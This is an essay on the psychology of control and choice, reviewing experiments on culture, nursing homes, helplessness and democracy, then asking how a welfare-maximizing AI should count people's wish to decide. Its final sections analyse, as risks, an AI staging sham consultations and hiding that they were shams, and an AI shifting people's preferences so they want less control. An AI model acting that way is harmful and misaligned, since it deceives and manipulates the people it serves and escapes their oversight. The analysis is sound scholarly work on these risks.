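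People may also care about different parts of a procedure. *Voice or Consistency* compares voice with Leventhal's consistency rule, which requires procedures to be applied the same way across people and over time. Someone who likes a strict hierarchy might not mind if her boss never asks her opinion, but might be angry if he changes the rules every month.

### When somebody else chooses

Two experiments that Iyengar and Lepper published in 1999 are the best-known challenge to the idea that everyone wants to choose for themselves. *What Drives Whom* (Hernandez and Iyengar, 2001) describes both. In one, about a hundred American children, some of European and some of Asian descent, worked on one of six activities. Some children picked the activity themselves, some had it picked by the experimenter, and some were told that their mothers had picked it. The European American children were more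 motivated when they chose for themselves, while the Asian American children were most motivated, and did best, when they thought their mothers had chosen.

The other experiment makes it less likely that the children preferred their mothers' choices only because they expected their mothers to know what they would enjoy. Fifth-graders played a computer maths game in which the only choices were trivial, such as which icon to use as a game piece. Asian American children learned more when they believed their classmates had made these choices than when they made them themselves. They learned least when they believed that younger children at a rival school had chosen. European American children did best when they chose for themselves.

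The Asian American children cared who decided, since they did better with their own choices than with the rival school's. This fits the relational view better than the delegation view, because the rival school could pick an icon as competently as anyone. However, the experiment with mothers had fewer than 20 children in each of its six groups, so its results need replication.

Bao and Lam (2008), in *Who Makes the Choice*, came fairly close to a replication with fifth-graders in Hong Kong. The children searched for hidden words in a grid of Chinese characters. In one experiment, 27 children picked the theme of their puzzle, and 31 were told (falsely) that their mothers had picked it. Another experiment, with 48 children, used their teacher instead:

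| | Motivation (1 to 6) | Words found |
|---|---|---|
| Child chose | 5.0 | 16.1 |
| Mother chose | 4.3 | 13.5 |
| Child chose | 5.0 | 16.7 |
| Teacher chose | 4.0 | 12.8 |

On average, these Chinese children did better when they chose for themselves, unlike the Asian American children. But children who felt especially close to their mother or teacher were about equally motivated whoever chose. Closeness made no clear difference to how many words the children found.

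Each experiment compared only two classes, one that chose and one that didn't, so the averages could differ because one class was livelier or better at word puzzles. The researchers also told the children who couldn't choose that other pupils had chosen for themselves. Some of the gap may therefore come from disappointment at missing out, as it did for the adults in Hildreth's experiment who learned they would not get the usual say.

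### Agreeing with a decision instead of making it

Deci and Ryan base their reply to Iyengar and Lepper on the point that people can act autonomously without making the decision themselves. A child who is glad to do the puzzle her mother picked can be as autonomous as one who picked it herself. On this account, autonomy is a universal need, and cultures differ in whose decisions people readily endorse.

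Bao and Lam tested this by asking 99 pupils why they did their schoolwork. They counted reasons such as enjoyment as autonomous, but not reasons such as the teacher's supervision. Children with more autonomous reasons were more motivated, however close they felt to their teacher. This is weak evidence that autonomy causes motivation, because a child who says she studies for fun is already saying that she is motivated.

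Larger studies use measures of well-being, which overlap less with the measure of autonomy. In 2018, Shi Yu and colleagues pooled 36 samples from the United States and East Asia. People who felt more autonomous also reported higher well-being. The correlation was a little under 0.5, and about as strong in East Asia as in the United States. This is good evidence that the two go together in both places, although being happy may also make people feel freer.

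It is much weaker evidence that people everywhere want to decide for themselves, because a nun who has vowed obedience could score very high on this kind of autonomy while someone else decides what she does all day.

A 2011 meta-analysis by Ronald Fischer and Diana Boer addresses the question of who decides more directly. They combined data on more than 400,000 people in 63 countries and found that psychological health tended to be better in more individualist countries, and that individualism predicted it better than national wealth did. But individualist countries also differ from others in their politics, religion and health care, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one between Swiss cantons, on a larger scale.

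### Education and class

Differences within a country can be as striking as those between countries. In 2005, the psychologists Alana Snibbe and Hazel Markus compared Americans with college degrees to Americans with only a high school education. Each person picked a pen, and the experimenter either let them keep it or gave them a different one. College graduates liked the pen they received less if it wasn't the one they had picked, while the high school group liked it about equally either way.

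Snibbe and Markus concluded that choosing matters more to graduates than to less educated people as a way of expressing themselves. But a graduate whose chosen pen was taken away also ended up with one she liked less, and may have minded that more than losing the choice. The less educated people may not have cared much about pens.

They also had people rate some CDs, choose between two of them, and rate them again. Graduates tended to like the chosen CD more afterwards and the rejected one less, while the others showed less of this change. Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, point out that this method can show a change even when choosing has no effect on what people like. Suppose a man usually gives one CD an 8 and another a 6, but happens to give both a 7 the first time. He will probably choose the one he usually prefers, and his next ratings will probably be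 further apart, as they would have been without the choice. The class difference could therefore mean that graduates had firmer opinions about the CDs. The same problem affects an experiment by Heine and Lehman, which found the change among North Americans but not among Japanese people.

In Levinson's survey of American adults, nearly everyone wanted a voice in medical decisions. People with more and less education differed mainly over who should make the final decision, with less educated people more likely to want the doctor to make it.

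### Age and personality

The wish to take part in medical decisions rose with age until about 45 and then fell. Older people may be less keen to make decisions, or they may be ill more often and know how tiring these decisions are. A survey that questions everyone only once also can't separate the effect of getting older from that of growing up when doctors expected more deference.

Children seem to respond to choice more than adults do. Patall, Cooper and Robinson (2008) combined 41 studies and found that giving people a choice increased their motivation by about 0.3 standard deviations, with a larger effect in children. But these studies measured how people respond to having a choice, and a child could work harder on a puzzle she picked without having wanted to pick it.

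Psychologists have also looked for a personality trait behind the wish for control. The most widely used measure is of *locus of control*, or whether people think their lives depend mainly on their own actions or on outside forces such as luck. People who credit outside forces tend to be more depressed, with a correlation of about 0.3. In 2013, Cecilia Cheng and colleagues compared 18 cultural regions and found that the link with anxiety was weaker in collectivist societies, but the link with depression was not. This suggests that feeling powerless is associated with low mood in many cultures. But locus of control doesn't measure how much control people want, because someone can believe she controls her life and wish she didn't have to.

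The desirability of control scale measures how much control people want, but it barely predicted the control premium. Questions about particular relationships have been better predictors. Platow's students wanted more of a say at work if they identified with their workplace, and in Guangzhou, attitudes to authority predicted how closely influence and commitment were related. Perhaps people don't bring a general desire for control to every decision, but want a say in some relationships and not in others.

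### What counts as having a say

In six studies for *Let your preference be your guide* (Savani, Markus and Conner, 2008), middle-class Indians took longer to choose than North Americans and were less likely to choose what they personally preferred. People may also disagree about whether they had a choice. In later experiments, Savani, Markus and other colleagues found that Americans reported making more choices in a day than Indians did, and were more likely to describe their actions as choices even when an experimenter had led everybody to do the same things. Indians were more likely to call an action a choice when it was a response to another person. Some people think they have a choice even when there is only one option, according to *The Paradoxical Consequences of Choice* (2019).

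This could explain much of what Brockner and colleagues found, because they also asked the students whether the new manager tried to involve them in decisions. The Chinese students gave the manager who decided alone 2.9 out of 5 for this, while the Americans gave the same manager 1.6. So the descriptions changed how involved the Americans felt by much more:

| | Change in felt involvement | Change in commitment | Commitment per point of involvement |
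|---|---|---|---|
| United States (scale 1–5) | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| China (scale 1–5) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| United States (scale 1–7) | 4.7 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Mexico (scale 1–7) | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

For each point by which they felt more involved, the Chinese and Mexican students became at least as much more committed as the Americans did. They may have cared just as much about being consulted, but have been slower to conclude that a manager was shutting them out. (The Chinese students also read the descriptions in English, which may have blurred the difference between the managers.)

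Brockner and colleagues reached a different conclusion by comparing students according to how involved they felt, regardless of which manager they had read about. In this comparison, involvement still mattered significantly more to the Americans than to the Chinese, but the difference between the Americans and the Mexicans was not significant. However, a student who thinks well of managers in general will feel both more involved and more committed, which could distort the comparison. The calculation in the table has a different weakness, because it is valid only if the descriptions affected commitment solely by changing how involved students felt.

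Other evidence suggests that choice matters less to some people. When researchers asked which message would best motivate workers, Indians were far more likely than Americans to pick one about obligations over one about personal choice. Yet in *The salience of choice fuels independence*, Americans, Singaporeans and Indians all said they would rather work for an organization that emphasized choice and would be more likely to speak up there.

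There is better evidence that cultures differ in which decisions people count as their own, and in what they count as being consulted, than that they differ in how much a say matters once people think a decision is theirs. Savani and colleagues found differences in what people counted as their own decisions even when everybody had done the same things. Nobody seems to have cleanly measured differences in how much a say matters. That would require finding decisions that people in each culture regard as equally their own and then taking those decisions away.

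## Does the wish for control last after control is lost?

James, who is 82, moves into a nursing home where the staff decide when he eats, when he goes to bed and who sits at his table. He complains for a month. A year later, he says he is content. It would be easy to conclude that he no longer cares about deciding for himself, but he could have changed in any of three ways:

| What has faded | How James feels about the arrangement | If the home offers him the choices back |
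|---|---|---|
| His desire to decide | He doesn't mind it | He turns them down |
| His distress at not deciding | He has got used to it | He takes them gladly |
| His ability to decide | He may still mind it | He struggles with them, or refuses because he doubts himself |

A survey of life satisfaction can't separate the first two, because James would give the same answer in both.

### Resisting a restriction or making peace with it

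Psychologists have made opposite predictions about people who lose a freedom. Jack Brehm proposed in his 1966 theory of *reactance* that people want a freedom more when someone threatens it. In an early experiment, people who learned they could not choose a particular record as a gift then rated it more desirable. In studies of *rationalization*, by contrast, people have persuaded themselves that what they were stuck with was good, or that what they couldn't have wasn't worth much.

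Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that people's reaction to a restriction depends on whether it is certain. They told 76 students that experts favoured lower speed limits in cities. Some students also read that the government would definitely lower the limits, and others that it would do so if a majority of officials voted for the change, which was likely. Compared with students who read only about the experts, those told the change was definite liked lower limits more, and those told it depended on a vote liked them less. Both differences appeared only among students who drove a lot.

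A second experiment tested whether the students had simply inferred that a law nobody could stop must be a good one. In it, 258 Americans read about a ban on using a phone while driving, either in the United States or in India. When the ban was certain, those who read about the American ban reported caring less about using a phone at the wheel than those who read about the Indian ban. When the ban might still fail, they reported caring more. Both groups had the same reasons to think the ban was sensible, so inference doesn't explain these differences well.

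The study had eight groups of about 32 people, so its detailed results are uncertain. The published significance levels for comparisons with people who read about no ban also look too favourable, because they were calculated as if each comparison involved four groups instead of two. Recalculating from the printed statistics gives a probability of about 6% that chance alone would produce a drop as large as the one in the value of phoning after a ban that was certain, and about 10% for the rise after a ban that was very likely. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the overall pattern, in which certain and uncertain bans pushed people in opposite directions.

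If the pattern is real, it is another reason to think the control premium is a poor guide to how people feel once they can no longer make a decision. Someone who names a price for keeping a decision can still keep it, which is when people exaggerate how much a freedom matters to them. But the experiment measured attitudes minutes after people read a few paragraphs. Laurin and colleagues also expect some restrictions to be too abhorrent for anyone to rationalize even when they are certain to take effect, such as a law under which the state arranges all marriages.

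Evidence from real changes gives the idea some support. Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, compared attitudes just before and just after three expected events: a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a limited smoking ban in Ontario and Donald Trump's first inauguration. In each case, people rationalized the new situation more in the days after it began than in the days before. Experience is an unlikely explanation, because people could hardly have learned much about a bottle ban in that time. However, attitudes can become more favourable and still be unfavourable overall, and flattering news coverage of the inauguration may have affected attitudes to Trump. The freedoms involved were also small, and nobody lost the right to vote when Trump took office.

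Acceptance may also depend on not thinking about the loss. In Laurin, Kay and colleagues' *Response to restrictive policies* (2013), people reacted favourably to a restrictive policy when the restriction wasn't pointed out to them, or when it was but they had too much else on their minds. A person who accepts a rule only while distracted from what it takes away still values the freedom to some degree.

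### Giving choices back in nursing homes

If people stopped wanting to decide after a long period without decisions, giving them back a few choices should do little for them. The best-known test of this, reported in Langer and Rodin's *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), took place in a nursing home in Hamden, Connecticut. The administrator told residents on one floor that they were responsible for themselves, and they could choose a plant to look after and a night to see a film. On another floor, the administrator stressed that the staff were responsible for residents' happiness, and the nurses watered the plants.

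Langer and Rodin reported that 93% of the first group improved over three weeks, while 71% of the second group got worse. In a follow-up 18 months later, 7 of the 47 residents in the first group had died, compared with 13 of the 44 in the second.

These results are much weaker than their fame suggests. The researchers assigned the treatments to floors, not individuals, so a kinder night nurse on one floor could have produced the whole difference. The World Database of Happiness, in *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, lists only 45 respondents and a non-response rate of 51%. The original analysis of deaths also contained an error. Hall notes in *Hotels and houseplants* that a correction a year later reduced the test statistic from 3.14 to 1.73, so a gap this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Even that figure is too low, because it treats the residents as if each had been assigned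 separately.

We can learn almost nothing about mortality from the deaths, because a study this small could easily miss a real effect. Hall therefore goes too far in concluding that there was no true effect. The improvement in mood and activity is suggestive, but the residents also got a plant, an encouraging talk and the impression that the administrator thought them capable, so respect could explain the improvement as well as choice could.

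Richard Schulz ran a smaller experiment at the same time, with 40 residents of a retirement home in four groups of ten. College students visited three of the groups for about two months. Residents in one group decided when the visits took place and how long they lasted. A second group had just as many visits and knew about them in advance but had no say. A third group got the same amount of company at unpredictable times, and the last group got no visits. The first two groups ended up healthier and happier than the other two, and did about equally well.

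In 1978 Schulz and Barbara Hanusa reported that two to three and a half years after the visits stopped, the residents who had benefited had declined sharply, while the others had stayed roughly stable. The residents who had only known about their visits in advance declined too, so the experiment doesn't show that it is worse to have control and lose it than never to have had it, though people often cite it as proof. Both groups that declined had lost a young visitor they could count on, which seems reason enough to be unhappy. With ten people in a group, a few illnesses could also change the result. The decline is still a good reason to be careful about offering frail people something for two months and then taking it away.

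### What helpless animals had learned

James's ability to decide might fade because he learns that nothing he does makes a difference. Martin Seligman and Steven Maier proposed something like this in 1967, after experiments on dogs. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes the design. One group of dogs could end each electric shock by pressing a panel. Each dog in a second group got the same shocks as a partner in the first, but its behaviour had no effect on them. A third group got no shocks. Later, all the dogs could escape a shock by jumping over a low barrier. The first and third groups learned this easily, but the second group mostly failed to.

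Seligman and Maier called this *learned helplessness*. On their theory, an animal learns that it has no control when the shock is as likely to end whether or not it acts:

$$P(\text{shock ends}\mid\text{act}) = P(\text{shock ends}\mid\text{no act}).$$

It then expects the same in future and stops trying.

In 2016 Maier and Seligman wrote that their original theory was backwards. Work on rats, mostly male, had shown that a long series of shocks strongly activates a group of cells in the brainstem, the dorsal raphe nucleus, and that this activation produces the passivity and fear. If a rat can stop the shocks by turning a wheel, part of its prefrontal cortex detects this and quiets those cells. Researchers can produce the same passivity without any shock by using a drug that activates the cells. So passivity is the default response to prolonged distress, and the animal instead learns that it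 has control. That learning also protects it when it later meets shocks it can't stop. The old theory had trouble explaining why the dogs' passivity wore off within two or three days, since a learned response would be expected to last longer.

The reversal changes what we should infer when someone stops trying. Under the old theory, he has drawn a conclusion about the world, perhaps a correct one. Under the new theory, he may have drawn no conclusion, and he may need a fresh experience of control more than an argument that control is possible. Under either theory, his passivity doesn't show that he no longer wants to escape.

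This doesn't prove that everyone needs control. Having control spared the rats some effects of the shocks, but their stress hormones rose just as much as those of rats without control, and they lost just as much interest in sugar water. The experiments also tested control over something painful, so they provide little evidence about someone whose affairs another person runs well.

### Democracy and the people who have lived under it

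When people in a country gain or lose a say in government, researchers can study how their wish for one changes over decades. Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln and Matthias Schündeln analysed 380,000 survey responses from 104 countries. According to Goethe University Frankfurt's *Love for democracy takes time*, they found that people support democracy more the longer they have lived under it. About 8.5 more years of democracy had the same effect on support as the difference between primary and secondary education.

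*(Successful) Democracies Breed Their Own Support* (Acemoglu, Ajzenman and colleagues, 2023) used about 560,000 responses from 110 countries to compare age groups in the same country that had lived under democracy for different lengths of time. It found that ten more years of democracy raised support for it by about 4% of a standard deviation, which is a small effect. If the effect adds up steadily, fifty years would move someone from the middle of the distribution to above about 58% of people.

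Several checks make it more plausible that living under democracy increases support for it. A country's democratic history before a person was born made no difference to their support for democracy, and time under democracy didn't affect unrelated attitudes, such as those about neighbours. The results were also similar among immigrants, whose experience of democracy depends on where they came from and when they left.

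Almost all of the effect came from democracies that delivered growth, peace, public services and honest government. Living under an unsuccessful democracy did not significantly increase support for democracy. This is good evidence for the instrumental view, because if having a say were enough to make people attached to it, support should have grown in poor and badly run democracies too. But the surveys asked which systems of government work well, including rule by a strong leader, by the army or by experts, and someone could think elections are a bad way to run an economy and still be furious at losing their vote.

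The two teams disagree about whether living under an autocracy builds support for it, which matters most for people who lose a democracy. Fuchs-Schündeln says that people get used to any political system, so citizens of a fallen democracy should gradually come to support whatever replaced it. Acemoglu and colleagues found no similar effect for autocracies, even successful ones. Taken literally, their results imply that people who lose a democracy keep the support for democracy they have built up, and that national support declines as younger people with no memory of voting replace them. A grandmother with forty years of democracy and a granddaughter with none would differ in their support by about 0.16 standard deviations. Neither study set out to follow the same individuals through the loss of a democracy, so both implications are extrapolations.

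Reactance might also occur on a national scale, with people valuing democracy more as they see it weakening. Some political scientists have argued that support behaves this way, like a thermostat, but the evidence has not held up well. *Revisiting the evidence on thermostatic response to democratic change* (2024) found that other reasonable ways of coding the same data give little or no support for the claim. The correction to Tai, Hu and Solt's *Democracy, public support, and measurement uncertainty* found that the effect disappears once the analysis accounts for how imprecisely surveys measure support.

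### Does well-being recover?

To see whether distress fades, researchers need to question the same people before a loss and for years afterwards. Few studies have done this for the loss of a right or of the power to make a decision. In Flèche's study of Swiss centralization, life satisfaction had almost recovered by the third year, but it had fallen very little to begin with, and people had kept their votes.

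Disability is a much bigger loss, and it often takes away control over daily life. Researchers using the same British household survey have disagreed about how far people recover from it. In 2007 Richard Lucas found little recovery. A year later, Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee estimated that people regain about 30% to 50% of the satisfaction they lose, with less recovery from severe disability. Disability also brings pain and lower income, so neither finding shows how people adapt to losing control alone. There seems to be no large panel study of, say, adults whose legal right to manage their own affairs passes to a guardian. Such a study would be among the most useful on this question, although it would still measure only distress and not whether people wanted the right back.

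### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in 1983 to describe *adaptive preferences*, which shift to fit what a person can get. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes Sweet Lemons*, tested the related idea that people come to see an outcome as more desirable the more likely it seems.

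Sen argues that such preferences make contentment a poor measure of how well people's lives are going. People who have been poor or powerless for a long time may learn to take pleasure in small mercies and not to want what they can't have. One of his examples is a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Among widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health. Only 2.5% of widows did, although Sen saw no reason to think that widows were healthier, and good reason to think that they were worse off. (Some of the widows may have known perfectly well that they were ill and thought it improper to complain, in which case only their answers had adapted.)

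The same problem arises with control. Suppose that when James moved in, he would have paid $50 a week to keep choosing his meals and his company, but a year later he would pay nothing. His loss is $2,600 a year by his earlier preferences and nothing by his present ones. It seems wrong to use only the later figure, because the loss of control itself produced it. If we did, taking away a freedom would seem to do almost no harm once people had got used to losing it, and the most thorough deprivation would seem the least harmful. James's contentment is real and good for him, but it can't settle whether he has lost something of value.

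The reply is that plenty of adaptation is sensible. A woman of forty who once hoped to play professional tennis is better off wanting something else, and nobody would say she is deceiving herself. Many disabled people say their lives are good because they have found new things to care about, and it is insulting to tell them that they only think so. James may have learned only after he stopped planning meals that he had been doing it out of habit and not, as he had always believed, because he enjoyed it. Cushman argues in *Rationalization is rational* that adjusting one's desires to fit one's past actions can be a useful way to learn, though the paper is about how people explain their own actions, not how they accept what others impose.

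I think the reply succeeds against anyone who would dismiss every adapted preference, but we still need a way to tell preferences people have really learned from sour grapes. Elster suggested seeing what happens when the option returns. If the fox gets a ladder and then finds the grapes delicious, his earlier contempt was sour grapes. If James has really learned that he prefers not to choose, he will still prefer not to choose when he can.

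James's first answer to this test could be misleading. The chance of getting a freedom back may make him want it more for a while, as it seems to have done with Laurin's drivers. He might also refuse because he is out of practice or afraid of being a nuisance. The home would therefore need to let him choose for some months, with help at first, and then ask whether he wanted to continue. Given what happened to Schulz's residents, the home should not start the test unless it is willing to let him keep the choices afterwards.

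## How a welfare-maximizing AI should count the wish for control

If the nursing home is wrong about whether James wants his choices back, one man is worse off. A *welfare-maximizing AI*, a system that chooses whatever it predicts will give people the most total well-being, could make the same mistake about millions of people. Its designers would have to settle what it does when it can make a better decision than the person concerned, but that person would rather decide.

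### Four policies

Suppose Kate has a bad back and could have either surgery or physiotherapy. An AI can predict better than she can which would leave her in less pain, but she wants to choose.

The AI could treat Kate's wish to decide as a mistake and ignore it. People often keep decisions because they overestimate how well they will choose, and some stop minding once they can no longer make the decision. If Kate picks the wrong treatment, she may be in pain for years, while the satisfaction of having chosen may fade within hours. This argument is strong when a bad choice would do lasting harm. But overconfidence can't explain why people pay to choose between two lotteries they like equally. And if choosing adds to Kate's well-being, an AI that maximizes her well-being has to count it.

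Alternatively, the AI could measure how much Kate would give up to choose for herself, and add that to the value of whatever she would choose. Her wish could then outweigh a slightly better treatment but not a much better one. People seem to make such trade-offs themselves. In a choice experiment, Schaap found that they weigh control against the benefits of delegating, and that the balance depends on the context.

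Rich people can pay more, so measuring the wish for control in money would give their wishes more weight unless the designers corrected for it. Adding up the prices of single decisions could also give the wrong total because, as Freundt and colleagues point out, the value of one more choice may depend on how much control a person has in the rest of her life. Kate might give up any one of 1,000 decisions for a dollar and still refuse to give up all of them for $1,000.

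The AI could instead leave some decisions to people, such as whether to have surgery, whom to marry and how to vote, no matter how much welfare it expected to gain by making them itself. The best argument for this is that the AI may be wrong, or may serve whoever controls it. Giving the wish for control a weight in the AI's calculations doesn't protect people against either problem, because the same AI estimates the weight.

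Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues give another reason in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values, and that some values may not be comparable on a single scale. They want AI systems to follow standards suited to their role, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. A standard for medical assistants might say that patients decide about surgery, regardless of what they would accept in exchange for giving up that decision.

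But somebody has to write the list. A strict ban on delegating would also burden people like the American parents who wished they had not had to choose. A milder rule would forbid the AI to take the decision from Kate but let her hand it over.

Applying the milder rule to every decision amounts to letting each person choose what to delegate. Kate knows whether she would mind, while the AI can only estimate it. Cass Sunstein argues in *Choosing Not to Choose* (2014) that insisting people choose when they would rather not can be paternalistic. He also sees a case for making people choose, because choosing helps them learn and develop their own values. An eighteen-year-old who delegates everything may never learn which decisions she would have liked to make herself.

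### A worked example

Figures from the 2026 experiment by Freundt and colleagues show how far the policies can differ. Suppose a decision is worth 100 points to everyone, apart from how they feel about choosing, and an AI would make it worth 110. Treat what people paid in the experiment, 14% on average to choose and 9% to avoid choosing, as points of well-being:

| | Share of people | Value of choosing | Net change if the AI decides |
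|---|---|---|---|
| Like choosing | 53.8% | 14 | −4 |
| Don't care | 19.1% | 0 | +10 |
| Dislike choosing | 27.1% | −9 | +19 |

If the AI decides for everyone, the average gain compared with everyone deciding alone is

$$0.538\times(-4) + 0.191\times 10 + 0.271\times 19 \approx 4.9.$$

If each person chooses whether to use the AI, those who like choosing can still decide for themselves and lose nothing. The average gain is then $0.191\times 10 + 0.271\times 19 \approx 7.1$.

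An AI that ignored people's wish for control would take over the decision and count a gain of 10 points per person, about twice the real gain. If it counted the wish at its average value of 5.1 points, it would get the total right but still take over, because 10 is more than 5.1. In both cases, more than half of people would be worse off. A strict ban on handing over the decision would produce no gain.

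The comparison depends on how much the AI improves the decision. If it improved the decision by only 3 points, taking over would leave people 2.1 points worse off on average, while letting each person choose whether to delegate would still leave them 3.8 points better off. If it improved the decision by 20 points, all three groups would do best to delegate, so taking over and letting people choose would have the same result.

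Individual choice is also better only if people use it well. Its 2.2-point lead would disappear if about 30% of those who would gain by delegating kept the decision anyway, or if the bother of being asked took 2.2 points from everyone.

This is only an illustration. It gives everyone in a group the group's average, although people differ within groups. If half of those who like choosing valued it at 4 points and the other half at 24, individual choice would gain 8.7 points instead of 7.1, because those who valued it at 4 would delegate.

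The data also come from choices between lotteries with tiny stakes, and the delegate was an anonymous person. If an AI seems more like a coin toss than a stranger, the coin-toss version of the experiment may be the better guide. With those figures, AI for everyone gains about 7.6 points and individual choice 8.2, so individual choice's lead shrinks to 0.6. *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy* (Freundt and Herz) found that people in all nine countries tended to value choosing for itself, but the differences between countries were stark.

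### When the delegate is an AI

Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, ran two laboratory experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, in which the same people could delegate to an AI and to a human. They delegated too little to both, even when they knew both would do better than they would, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. The researchers suggest that apparent distrust of algorithms may be mostly a general wish to decide. This fits the finding that people pay less to avoid a coin toss than to avoid a stranger's choice. However, overconfidence could also make people reluctant to delegate to anyone.

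In *Choosing to choose or not* (Shoval, Karsh and Eitam, 2022), participants tried both choosing for themselves and having a computer choose, with identical outcomes, and then selected which to repeat. About 83% selected choosing for themselves. Overconfidence can't explain this result, but some participants may just have found it dull to watch a computer.

People may also care how the AI decides. *Trust in interactions with AI systems*, an undated research summary, reports that most people were happy to let an algorithm pick whichever lottery paid more on average. Noticeably fewer delegated to an algorithm that tried to infer their preferences from their earlier choices, and dissatisfaction with its picks was not the main reason. People may therefore prefer a simple rule to an algorithm that guesses what they want, which is a difficulty for a welfare-maximizing AI because it has to infer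 what each person wants.

Most of these experiments involve tasks that nobody cares about much. For Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, 289 American adults considered AI agents, which carry out tasks on a person's behalf, for 45 ordinary activities. Each person rated nine of them, saying how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it:

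| | Wanted the AI to do none of it | Wanted the AI to do all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 31.8% | 10.0% |
| All nine areas of life | 16.0% | 15.0% |

The figures for personal finance are a good argument for letting people choose, because any single policy would go against many people's wishes. Overall, though, people's answers depended more on whether they trusted the AI than on what they would lose by not doing the task themselves. Each additional point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with 0.47 points more automation, while each additional point of worry about a less fulfilling life was associated with only 0.08 points less. Whether the results of a task affected a person's well-being or identity made no clear difference.

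Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people want "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work but humans stay involved or keep the final say. One participant wanted an agent to act alone but ask before confirming any appointment. But only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly asked for review, approval or a final say. The rest of the participants may have taken this for granted or not cared. The participants had all used AI before and mostly liked it, so the public may be less willing to delegate.

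### Appeals and hearings

A person who can't make the decision may still want a say in it. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested whether this is only to correct the AI's mistakes. They had 1,919 American job seekers choose repeatedly between two imaginary hiring systems, whose features varied at random:

| Feature | Increase in the chance of choosing the system (percentage points) |
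|---|---|
| A human decides after the AI makes suggestions | 29 |
| The AI wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants instead of 30% | 29 |
| Rejected applicants can have a human look again | 16 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 13 |
| An independent body checks the system for bias | 7 |

The value of an appeal hardly changed when the AI wrongly rejected 30% of qualified applicants instead of 10%, and the researchers could rule out a change of more than about three percentage points. On the instrumental view, the appeal should be worth clearly more at the higher rate, because it has three times as many mistakes to correct.

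This is good evidence that people don't carefully work out what an appeal would do for them. It is weaker evidence that they value an appeal for itself, because the descriptions didn't say how often appeals succeeded. A quick reader may treat "available" as better than "not available" without thinking about the error rate.

People seem to think that a machine judge is less fair than a human one. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, found that this gap narrowed when the parties had a hearing before the AI and its decisions were easier to interpret. In some circumstances, people thought the robot court was no less fair. The human judge's advantage seemed to come more from beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than from doubts about whether the parties could speak, which fits the instrumental view better than the relational one.

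The Nation (2026) objects that robot judges only compute, so they can't make people feel that somebody has listened. The experiments suggest that some people may feel this anyway. The more serious worry is that a court could make people feel heard without listening to them.

### Consultation for show

*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 7,651 people evaluated decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. When a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say, the gap in perceived fairness disappeared, even if the human hardly scrutinized the recommendation. The gap closed fully among White and conservative participants but only partly among some others. A system designed to raise fairness ratings could therefore do so by having a judge approve whatever the algorithm recommends.

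If people feel better when they are asked for their views, an AI could raise measured welfare by asking everyone and ignoring the answers. Being ignored can make people angrier than not being asked, but only if they find out. Suppose that, compared with not being asked, residents each gain 2 points of welfare if they believe a consultation is real and lose 6 if they discover it was a sham. Staging the consultation then raises average welfare whenever the chance of discovery is below 25%. A welfare-maximizing AI would therefore have a reason to stage it and to hide the evidence that it was a sham.

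Hearing people after a final decision is deceptive only if you let them think they might change it. The official who tells Anna that her award is fixed and then asks about her cellar is being honest with her.

An outside auditor could check whether residents influenced an AI's decision by running a copy of the AI on the same case with different submissions. Nobody can do this with a human official, because he can't be put back in the same state of mind to see what he would have done if Anna had said something else. If a thousand different sets of submissions all led to the same bus route, the residents had no influence. This wouldn't prove that the consultation was a sham, because one route might be best whatever people said, but the AI's operators would need to explain why the submissions made no difference.

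### Making people want less control

A welfare-maximizing AI could also close the gap between what people want and what they get by changing what they want. Suppose it could take over one decision a day from a woman who values making it at 14 points and would gain 10 from the AI's better judgement. She would be 4 points worse off each day. But suppose the AI could reduce the value she puts on choosing to zero after 10 days by reminding her how badly she used to choose. She would then gain 10 points a day. Measured by the value she puts on choosing on each day, she would break even on day 14 and be 3,510 points ahead after a year.

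Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem mathematically. Let $\theta_t$ stand for a person's outlook at time $t$, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. $R_\theta$ is how somebody with outlook $\theta$ rates what happens when the AI takes action $a_t$ and the situation changes from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$. An AI could maximize either of these totals:

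$$\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

The total on the left scores each moment by the person's outlook at that moment. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he doesn't want to see. The first one counts as −100 but turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that counts as +100. If there are more than two rounds, the AI gets the highest total by converting him. They argue that systems trained to maximize clicks already have this kind of incentive.

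The total on the right measures everything by the person's outlook at the start. It would stop the AI from talking the woman out of her wish to decide, but it can also lock people into the outlook they started with. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI first measures his preferences, the AI will keep him one. It might also keep a fifteen-year-old boy who is glad to leave everything to an AI just as dependent at thirty.

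Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences count. Each one either encourages the AI to influence people in ways they may not want or is so cautious that the AI would often do nothing. They conclude there may be no straightforward solution but are cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably without having solved the problem.

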